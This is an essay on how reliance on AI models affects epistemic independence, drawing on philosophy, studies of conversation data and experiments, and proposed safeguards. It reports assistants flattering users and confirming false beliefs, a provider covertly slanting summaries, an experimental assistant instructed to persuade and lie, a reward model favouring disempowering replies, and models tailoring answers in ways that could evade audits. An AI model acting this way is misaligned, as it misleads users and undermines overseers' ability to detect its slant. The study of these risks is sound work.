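Nobody can check everything they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) says he believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct, though he has no evidence for either and lacks the mathematics to follow relativity. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because a person can have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for them. For example, a patient whose doctor says her blood pressure is high can rationally believe it without knowing the studies behind the threshold, because she has reason to think that doctors have studied the question.

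Hardwig considers the ideal of always thinking for oneself romantic and unrealistic. Someone who pursued it would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who trusted experts. A patient who asks a second doctor about the first's advice is still relying on doctors. *Why Think for Yourself?* (Matheson, 2022) describes the resulting tension. A healthy intellectual life seems to include working some things out alone, but someone who cares about the truth should use the best way of finding it, which is usually to ask somebody else.

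In *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, Nguyen explains that independence under these conditions can still mean that people gather their own reasons for trusting one source and not another, instead of accepting every claim to authority at face value. Some fields have what Nguyen calls a litmus test, a result that outsiders can judge. A passenger can't assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations but can see that planes rarely fall out of the sky. People can then extend their trust to connected fields, for example from nuclear engineering to the theoretical physics it depends on, and withdraw it if the results go wrong.

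An assistant makes such judgments harder because it answers in the same fluent style whether or not the field has a litmus test. The office worker finds out within a day whether its advice on the boiler worked, but she may never find out whether the housing law lowered rents, since rents also depend on wages, interest rates and new building. Hardwig also points out that a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. An assistant's answer about rents may rest on careful studies or on opinions common in its training text, and the wording may not show which.

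### Persuasion, manipulation and indoctrination

Someone's beliefs can be changed without reducing their independence. Suppose the office worker asks whether the housing law will lower rents. Her assistant describes what happened in three cities with similar laws, links to the studies and mentions the ones that disagree. This is persuasion by reasons, because she can inspect the evidence, and different evidence would have led to a different answer.

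Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of force. Each has trouble with some cases. Nagging is manipulative but not hidden, and dressing up for a job interview influences people without giving them reasons, though few would call it manipulation. In a clearer case, a provider secretly instructs its assistant to build support for the housing law. The office worker asks for a neutral summary and gets one that mentions lower rents but not the park. Every sentence is true, but the provider has acted to keep her from thinking of an objection.

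Every summary leaves something out, so the provider might say that it couldn't avoid influencing her one way or the other. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to deliberately bump his rival for a job out of the door.

Many definitions of manipulation require someone to intend the effect. When an assistant flatters its user because its training rewarded flattery, perhaps no one intended the effect. The flattery can still impair the user's judgment, so an assistant could threaten independence even if no one is manipulating the user.

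Philosophers disagree about whether teaching counts as indoctrination because of its method or its result. On one theory, indoctrination means getting students to accept a belief without weighing the reasons for and against it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Indoctrination* (2022) objects that students can learn arguments for a belief, along with rebuttals to its critics, and still seem indoctrinated. The philosopher Harvey Siegel discusses Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena's view that indoctrination is teaching that produces closed-minded belief. An assistant could have this effect on a child who used it from age nine if it always treated one view of family life as settled and answered every objection. At twenty, she might defend the view fluently but be unable to take criticism of it seriously.

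### The argument for a threat

The argument that assistants threaten independence has four steps:

1. People rely on an assistant for many of their beliefs.
2. They can't easily check what it tells them.
3. Other people, mainly at the company that provides it, set its slant.
4. What users believe therefore comes to depend on what those other people choose.

A provider could have this power without ever misusing it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a servant with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, someone who would believe whatever her assistant told her depends on its provider even while all the answers are true. The same could apply to a village with one priest or one newspaper. The threat from assistants therefore depends on how much people rely on them, how well they check the answers, and how far their beliefs would move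 if the slant of those answers changed.

### How much people rely on assistants

Few people get most of their beliefs from an assistant. Only 13 percent of American adults told Pew that they got news from chatbots, and most conversations are about practical tasks. But users do less of the research on each question they ask. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *Position* that AI can combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single step. With an ordinary search engine, the office worker would see several sources, choose which to open and notice where they disagreed, whereas her assistant does all this before she reads anything.

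In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more worrying kinds of reliance in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used a language model to rate how much each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over value judgments or important decisions to Claude.

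| Possible effect on the user | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% |
| Handing over value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 0.01–0.1% |
| Handing over decisions and actions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to the AI | 0.01–0.1% |

Milder cases were much more common in some subjects. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these effects, as did about 5 percent of those on health or on society and culture. In software development, the largest category, the figure was below 1 percent. If the office worker's 35 to 200 yearly requests for personal advice resembled the relationship conversations, about 3 to 16 of them would have at least moderate potential.

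The assistant created a risk of false beliefs mostly by agreeing with users, and less often by inventing facts. These conversations were most often about what another person thought or felt, which the assistant could not know. Some users asked for word-for-word messages to send to a partner, and a few later regretted sending them because the words weren't their own. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so training on such ratings could make the problem worse.

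The figures describe what could have happened. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, but they saw only one conversation at a time and would have missed anyone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it. The ratings are also rough. The model's rating was within one level of the human raters' more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The study was also not designed to measure independence itself. Someone who accepted every answer without thinking would not count as disempowered if the answers were accurate and fitted her values.

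Some young people worry about their own reliance. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, and 74 agreed that they were dependent. Participants associated dependence with constant use, saving effort, handing over tasks and a sense that their abilities were fading. Those who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires, many of which draw on research into addiction. The participants were volunteers, so the share who felt dependent doesn't apply to young adults in general.

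### Whether users notice wrong answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, provide the most direct evidence on whether people check what assistants tell them. They gave psychology students 30 questions with two possible answers each, on subjects such as physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

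The table shows how many students switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Feedback after each answer? | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| The one the student was surest about, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
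| The one the student was surest about, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who got feedback trusted the bad assistant less, though 61 percent still followed it on a question they were unsure about. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be chance. In the earlier experiment, students without feedback said the bad assistant had been wrong more often, but they followed it just as much.

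An assistant's good record also made people easier to mislead. On the questions in the third row, students had been about 95 percent sure of a correct answer. After four conversations in which the assistant turned out to be right, two thirds of them gave up that answer for a false one. Barnes worried that people would extend trust from matters they could check to matters they couldn't, and here this happened within five short conversations. In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time.

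What people already know gives them some protection against an assistant's mistakes. In the first conversation, before the assistant had any track record, it persuaded 84 percent of the students who disagreed with it when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. The students felt confident about those questions. On questions they were unsure about, false answers were as persuasive as true ones. People often ask an assistant about things they don't know, which is when they are least able to catch its mistakes.

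Jones and colleagues made it unusually hard for students to check the assistant's answers. They told the students not to look anything up, and chose questions so counterintuitive that the students initially did no better than guessing. They also instructed the assistant to persuade and allowed it to lie. An ordinary assistant is right far more often, so following it is often sensible. But the experiment shows that if an assistant became unreliable on a subject where users don't get quick feedback, they might not notice.

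*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that citations alone don't give users "epistemic access", the practical ability to inspect, understand and contest the basis of an answer. Users also have to open the sources, and few people click the ones cited in Google's AI summaries. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning.

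### Mill's objection and the provider's power

A provider can change an assistant's slant for every user with a single instruction, although much of the slant that models share seems to come from their training text. John Stuart Mill raised a similar concern about state schools in *On Liberty* (1859), calling a general state education "a mere contrivance for molding people to be exactly like one another" (reprinted in Lapham's Quarterly). He argued that it would mould people to suit whoever held power, whether a monarch, a priesthood or the majority, and that the better it worked, the more it would tyrannise the mind. Mill thought that state education should exist, if at all, only as "one among many competing experiments".

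Assistants already compete with one another, which answers part of the objection that they make opinions more uniform. But competition protects variety only if the products differ, and most leading models lean the same way. John Stuart Mill supported compulsory public exams, as long as questions on disputed subjects such as politics and religion tested only whether pupils knew what opinions people held and their reasons for them. An assistant that explains the reasons on each side of a debate over a housing law follows much the same rule.

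The covert persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that a provider's choices currently have little effect on opinions about a single policy. The argument that reliance on assistants threatens epistemic independence is probably stronger for obscure questions, such as a choice between two unfamiliar candidates for judge, and would become stronger for all questions if people stopped using other sources.

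### Whether assistants weaken or build judgment

Defenders of schooling can reply to Mill that schools also teach people to judge for themselves. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) argues that teaching develops the capacity for open-minded deliberation that critics accuse it of bypassing. 1000-Word Philosophy adds that pupils may have to accept some principles of reasoning without question before they can think critically. The Kenyan scholarship programme gives this reply some support, since the girls who got more schooling became less willing to accept political authority. Schools also eventually withdraw their help, as pupils take exams alone and then leave, whereas a person can keep consulting an assistant for the rest of their life.

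Evidence on whether assistants build judgment is mixed and mostly indirect. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) reviews studies that link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, particularly among younger people and when the use is unstructured. Much of this research is correlational. In a 2025 survey of 666 people in Britain, for example, Michael Gerlich found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more.

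In a randomised experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. This is good evidence that help with a task can reduce what people learn from it, but the quiz covered one technical skill and didn't test how well people judge sources or arguments.

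Losing a skill doesn't always make someone less independent. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The loss matters if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. The office worker could forget how to format a letter without much harm, but if she lost the habit of asking who benefits from a claim, she would be easier to mislead on every subject.

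Assistants can also teach. *Althea* (2026) cites an analysis of 250,000 Claude conversations that found the assistant actively teaching in about two thirds of them, though nobody measured whether users understood more afterwards. It also cites a test in which assistants scored moderately low on correcting misinformation that appeared alongside a question. The typical reply didn't repeat the false claim but didn't point it out either, so users were no better prepared to recognise it next time.

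### How assistants can help people judge

Without an assistant, people would ask a relative, read a social media feed or go without an answer, rather than reason alone from good evidence. An assistant may well be the better source. Hardwig argues that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's own. Many people who can't afford a lawyer or get a quick appointment with a doctor can now ask an assistant. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, suggest that AI could widen access to specialised knowledge and adapt explanations to each learner, though they also warn of lost skills and of "epistemic drift" if systems depart from human standards of knowledge.

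Assistants can also correct widespread mistakes. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT discuss economics with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus among academic economists on questions such as the benefits of rent control or whether tax cuts pay for themselves. In the group that saw no warning about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34 percent of people gave it up completely. Regression to the mean probably explains some of the fall, because the researchers selected people who agreed with a misconception and had no group that skipped the conversation. But the effect is large, and the conversations about conspiracy theories, which did have a control group, reduced belief for at least two months.

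An assistant could also help expose manipulation. The office worker might paste in a campaign leaflet on the housing law and ask what it leaves out, or ask whether an urgent message from her bank looks genuine. This works less well if her assistant shares the leaflet's slant, because it may overlook the same omission, and a second assistant trained on similar text may too.

A person can therefore have more accurate beliefs and yet be less independent. Someone who accepts every answer from an accurate assistant may know more than a neighbour who checks everything badly, but she is less able to cope if the assistant gets worse. Nguyen discusses Philip Nickel's related point that people who know the reasons for a belief can adapt it when circumstances change, whereas someone who has only memorised that egg yolks are unhealthy will not. An assistant partly solves this problem because its user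 can ask again later and get an updated answer, but she has to think of asking, and the provider has to keep the answer up to date.

### Which protections have been tested

Proposed protections address different steps of the argument, and the strongest evidence concerns the simplest of them, a warning before a conversation.

| Protection | What it is meant to improve | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
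| Warnings and AI literacy | Users' scrutiny of answers | Randomised experiments with single conversations |
| Prompts to think first | Users' scrutiny of answers | Experiments on AI-assisted decisions |
| Outside audits | Knowledge of an assistant's slant | Audits find open leanings; their power to find hidden ones is largely untested |
| Switching provider | Dependence on one company | No direct test of its effect on beliefs |
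| Developers' published rules | How providers use their power | Partial tests of whether models follow them |
| EU ban on manipulative techniques | Deliberate manipulation | No measured effect on users' beliefs |

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand had 3,208 participants talk to GPT-4.1 about housing policy or to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions. Beforehand, they warned some participants that language models can sound confident while being wrong, and that someone may have prompted the models to persuade or to present one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in participants' views by about half. Also telling them which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference.

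That leaves about half of the effect, and participants read the warning just before a single conversation. If the office worker saw a warning every day for ten years, she might soon stop noticing it. Jones and colleagues told all their students that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically, but most still followed a consistently wrong assistant on questions they were unsure about. Pointing out a possible motive to persuade may work better than pointing out possible errors, though no experiment has compared the two. Warnings also failed in the experiments on slanted writing suggestions.

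Warnings about an assistant's bias can also make people less receptive to accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison told some participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and showed them a picture of Sam Altman with a politician from that party. The assistant was then 28 percent less effective at correcting economic misconceptions, and the share of participants who gave up their misconception completely fell from 34 to 22 percent. Participants who saw the warning scrutinised the assistant harder, writing more and arguing more, but on these questions its answers matched the view that most economists hold.

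Good protection would therefore make people better at telling sound answers from unsound ones, but neither experiment tested for this. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching people with weakened examples of flattery and false authority, much as a vaccine uses a weakened virus. According to the paper, lasting resistance probably takes longer experience, such as handing in AI-written work and facing the consequences. The results of Jones and colleagues fit this view, since students became more discerning only when they saw the right answers. A literacy course could give pupils that feedback by having them question an assistant on subjects where the teacher can point out its mistakes.

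Designers can also slow users down. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* cites research in which reflective prompts, or steps that force people to think before they accept a suggestion, restored some of their critical scrutiny. Estonia's school app takes a similar approach, but some pupils prefer a rival that answers straight away. A company that added such steps for adults could lose customers for the same reason.

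Outside audits help detect slants that individual users can't reliably detect alone. Suppose an assistant slants 5 percent of its political answers, and the office worker carefully checks ten of the roughly 105 she gets in a year. Her chance of catching at least one slanted answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, and one slanted answer wouldn't prove a pattern. An auditor who checked 100 answers would have a more than 99 percent chance of catching at least one. Relying on the auditor is compatible with epistemic independence as long as she has reason to trust the auditor's methods. But models can answer differently depending on who seems to be asking, so an audit may miss the slant in an assistant that has years of information about its user.

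Switching providers would make her less dependent on one company, and users of the covert chatbot were slightly less willing to keep using it. Switching helps less if the alternatives lean the same way, or if she would lose her assistant's ten years of memory. EU data protection law gives people the right to transfer personal data they have provided to one company to a competitor, but regulators' guidance excludes what the company has inferred about them, which may be much of what makes an old assistant useful. Using two assistants at once might be more practical, but its effect on people's ability to catch errors is unknown.

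The largest developers have published rules on how their models may influence users. OpenAI's Model Spec bars its models from pursuing their own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should respect users' right to reach their own conclusions and encourage independent thinking over reliance. Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind used to score answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave higher scores to replies with more potential to disempower the user. A company can also rewrite its rules, but auditors and journalists can at least hold it to the ones it publishes.

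The EU's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

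An assistant that talked a user out of medical treatment by deceiving her could meet these conditions. A summary that slightly raised her support for a housing law probably would not, because a regulator would struggle to show either that it changed her decision or that it caused significant harm. The ban also does not cover open argument, although open argument has proved more persuasive than covert argument. Velez and colleagues consider open persuasion easier to regulate, since users and officials can see it happening. But a law against it would have to distinguish a company's campaign from an honest answer to someone who has asked to hear the case for one side.
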